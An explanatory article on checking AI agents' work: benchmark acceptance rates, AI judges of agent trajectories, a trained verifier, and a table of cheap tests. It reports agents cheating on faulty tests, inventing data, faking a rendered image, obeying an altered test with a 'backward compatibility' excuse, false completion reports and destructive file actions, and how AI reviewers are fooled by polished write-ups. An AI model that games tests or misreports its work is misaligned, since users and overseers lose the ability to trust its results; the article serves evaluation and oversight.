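These rates describe models from 2025, and newer models vary widely. In Vaid's experiments with faulty tests, Opus 5.5 never cheated and GPT-5.6 Luna often did. A model that never cheats on impossible tasks may still leave half of a possible task undone. Users can run a similar check by including an impossible item in a task. For example, a user who asks an agent to find 20 figures can include one that is not in the files. If the agent returns all 20, it has invented at least one.

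### Acceptance by the person who needs the work

A program can pass every test and still be useless to the person who asked for it. METR found that code written by agents often passed its tests but was not good enough to merge into the main version of the project. Tests check what a program does in particular situations, but maintainers also have to read the code, extend it and keep it consistent with the rest of the project, which tests rarely cover.

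This limitation matters more now that test scores are close to the maximum. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that by September Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of a well-known set of software repair tasks. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because it no longer distinguishes between them.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a reasonable client would accept the work, which is a stricter standard. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent's score is the share of projects where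 its work is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. The newer models also had better harnesses, with up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, so better models don't explain all of the gain. Stronger models have come out since July, so the current figure is probably higher.

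One project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, but had made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model it also delivered. The model was malformed and had no surface textures, which anyone would have seen by opening the file but not by looking only at the picture.

Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, decides each project by a majority of three evaluators and reports that evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. Because most of the work is rejected, agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 5% of projects would agree 90.5% of the time. Human evaluation is also slow and expensive, and rejected work may be an honest failure. But it is the only one of these tests that measures what the user cares about, and anyone can run a small version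 on their own work, as Hong and colleagues did at Epoch.

### Review by another AI

People can't read thousands of long trajectories, so developers increasingly ask another model to do it. Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges on trajectories in which people had already marked the first mistake. Each judge read the whole trajectory and had to name the step with the first mistake or say there was none.

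No judge found the right step in even a third of the long coding or computer-use runs. In coding, scores ranged from 7.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 26.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In computer use, GPT-5.5 led with 32.3%. Judges did better on the much shorter science runs, where GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%. Their wrong answers were often close. Accepting answers within three steps of the right one raised GPT-5.5's coding score from 21.9% to 48.7%. Being that close might be enough for a developer who is going to read that part of the run anyway.

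Deciding whether a run contains any mistake should be easier. The coding set has 306 failed runs and 294 correct ones, and the published rates for four of the judges work out as follows.

| Judge | Failed runs caught | Failed runs missed | Correct runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 251 | 55 | 161 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 216 | 90 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 190 | 116 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 209 | 50 |

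GPT-5.5 caught far more failures than Opus 4.6, but mainly because it flagged far more runs of every kind. It judged 384 of the 600 runs correctly, or 64%, compared with 57% for Opus 4.6. A judge that called every run a failure would have been right 51% of the time.

Such a judge would be even less useful for an agent that seldom fails. Suppose that 10 of every 100 runs fail and the judges keep the same error rates. GPT-5.5 would catch eight of the ten failures but also flag 49 of the 90 good runs, so a person would have to check 57 runs to find eight failures. Opus 4.6 would flag about 18 runs and catch only three of the failures. About 8% of the runs it passed would be failures, barely below the 10% among all runs.

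Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges detect failure much more reliably in computer use than in coding. That seems to be largely because more of the computer-use runs had failed (541 of 721). GPT-5.5 caught about 529 of them, but it also flagged about 144 of the 180 correct runs as failures.

These judges could only read the record, whereas a person would usually settle the matter by running the code or inspecting the files. The judges also predate the strongest current models, and the human labels are not perfect.

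### Training a small verifier

Models can improve at this with practice. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier that is tiny by current standards, with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They gave Gemini 3 Flash runs in which every step was already labeled correct or incorrect, and had it explain each label. They kept a run's explanations only if the verdicts in them matched all the labels, and trained Scout to imitate the explanations they kept.

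Then they used reinforcement learning. Scout wrote several analyses of each run and earned more for verdicts that matched the labels. The design of this reward is instructive, because an obvious choice would have taught Scout to approve everything. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If the reward were the average of the two, Scout could call every step correct and earn 0.5 without finding a single mistake. The researchers multiplied them instead. For a run that contains mistakes, the reward is

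$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where $v$ is 1 if Scout recognises that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. In a run with 27 correct steps and three wrong ones, suppose that Scout clears 24 of the correct steps and catches two of the wrong ones. Then $R_c$ is 0.89 and $R_i$ is 0.67, and the reward is about 0.71. Calling every step correct now earns nothing. For a run without mistakes, Scout earns the full reward only if it clears every step.

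Early in training, Scout may catch none of the mistakes in a run. Without the second term, all its analyses would then score zero, and it would have nothing to learn from.

Scout located mistakes better than the large judges, including in science runs, a field absent from its training. The researchers also used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 81.8% for a single attempt by Opus 4.6. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so Scout's advantage over a single attempt is seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, only slightly more than the 76.8% for a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

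Choosing among attempts cannot help if they have all failed, and making several attempts takes more compute than making one. Scout may also become less accurate as agents change, because it learned from the mistakes of 2025 models.

### Why a good write-up misleads reviewers

A reviewer, human or AI, often starts from the agent's own account of the work. The agent chooses what goes into that account, and it is usually easier to accept a plausible reason than to check it. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which Opus 4.1 had to stop a database program from using outdated setting names. An altered test required the program to prefer the outdated name. The agent complied, and explained that this would preserve "backward compatibility". The AI reviewer accepted the explanation, although the change contradicted the purpose of the task. (The agent that left Greenblatt's conversion unfinished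 gave the same excuse.)

In these tests, AI reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% in large software projects. A large project has more places to hide a shortcut and more believable reasons to make an odd change. It isn't clear whether Opus 4.1 meant to deceive anyone or had misunderstood the task, but the reviewer had to catch the mistake either way.

Good presentation can mislead a reviewer even when the work comes without an explanation. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of the older models' work as people did. Among newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 8.3%. The judge overstated the newer models' success two- to threefold, but it ranked the models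 almost correctly, so it could still help track progress.

According to the Center, a judge has to open the files in professional software and examine them, which agents still do badly. That explains why the judge missed the fake bathroom picture. It doesn't fully explain why the error grew with newer models, since the judge was no worse at using software than before. Perhaps the newer models had improved the appearance of their work faster than its substance, so the old threshold was too low.

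Code can also look better than it is. Wang, Qian and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the source code of the 50 newly built agents without running it. Leaving out Qwen3.6, agents that later scored zero on the new cases averaged 44.2 and the others 45.8, so reading the code barely distinguished agents that did nothing useful from those that did something. Running the agents was far more informative. Of 270 recorded attempts at new cases, 157 produced no valid result, and nearly half of those crashed within one second.

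Admissions of failure were more reliable than claims of success. Wang, Qian and colleagues compared the coding agents' final reports with records of the agents' work. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed the work was complete, but none of the 21 that admitted something was missing or had failed. The comparison counted only false statements about work already done, so a report could pass even if the agent it described failed every new case.

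It probably helps to show a reviewer the original request and the finished files before the agent's account of the work. The Center for AI Safety reports getting better results by having a second agent act as a demanding client that opens the files, takes screenshots and sends the work back until it approves the result. But the first agent is then working to get the second agent's approval, so that approval is weak evidence of quality, and a different reviewer should make the final check.

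### Choosing a test

The table suggests a cheap first test for each kind of false or incomplete work. Several take less than a minute.

| Problem | Cheapest test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parts left out but reported as done | Ask the agent whether it did each part | Omissions that it doesn't notice or admit |
| A program that looks complete but doesn't run | Run it on one new input | Errors that occur only with other inputs |
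| Work fitted to the examples | Try several new examples | Requirements that these leave out too |
| The usual answer to an unusual request | Change one rule and see whether the answer changes | Habits that the new rule doesn't affect |
| Edited tests, or code that recognises them | Run the original tests and a few hidden ones on a separate machine | Faults that no test covers |
| Invented data | Ask for one item that doesn't exist, or trace a few values to their source | Inventions outside the sample |
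| A lucky result reported as an improvement | Repeat the final experiment | A measure that was flawed from the start |
| A picture or summary in place of the real product | Open the underlying file | Flaws that only a specialist would see |
| Damage done along the way | List the files that the agent deleted or overwrote | Harm elsewhere, such as emails it sent |
| Work that passes its tests but is no use | Have the person who needs it try it | Problems that appear months later |

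Damage by an agent is easy to overlook. In the safety audit by Rahman and colleagues, a simple search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Comparing the files before and after the run should catch more, since most of those actions overwrote or deleted something.

### When experts disagree

All of these tests need somebody who can recognise good work. Experts may disagree about a research plan, a legal strategy or a design for a new institution, as the two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. AI graders don't remove the problem. In GDPval, an OpenAI study of professional tasks cited by the Center for AI Safety, an automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

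Two economists may disagree about whether an agent's forecast is sensible and still agree that it used the wrong year's data or described an analysis it never ran. A user can check whether the cited sources exist, whether the agent reported the results that went against its conclusion, and whether a second agent that starts from the same data gets similar figures. It also helps to have the agent write down, before it begins, which findings would change its conclusion, so that a reviewer can later check whether those findings turned up and what the agent did about them.

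These checks can show that the agent did what it reported, but not that its judgment was good. Having several experts review the work separately, and publishing how much they disagreed, at least keeps one favourable opinion from being mistaken for agreement. If the work makes a prediction, it can eventually be checked against an outcome the agent could not have seen, though perhaps not before somebody has to act on it. The hardest case is an agent that has learned from experts' ratings what experts find convincing. Its work might convince most reviewers even if it was wrong, and adding reviewers with the same tastes would not expose the error.
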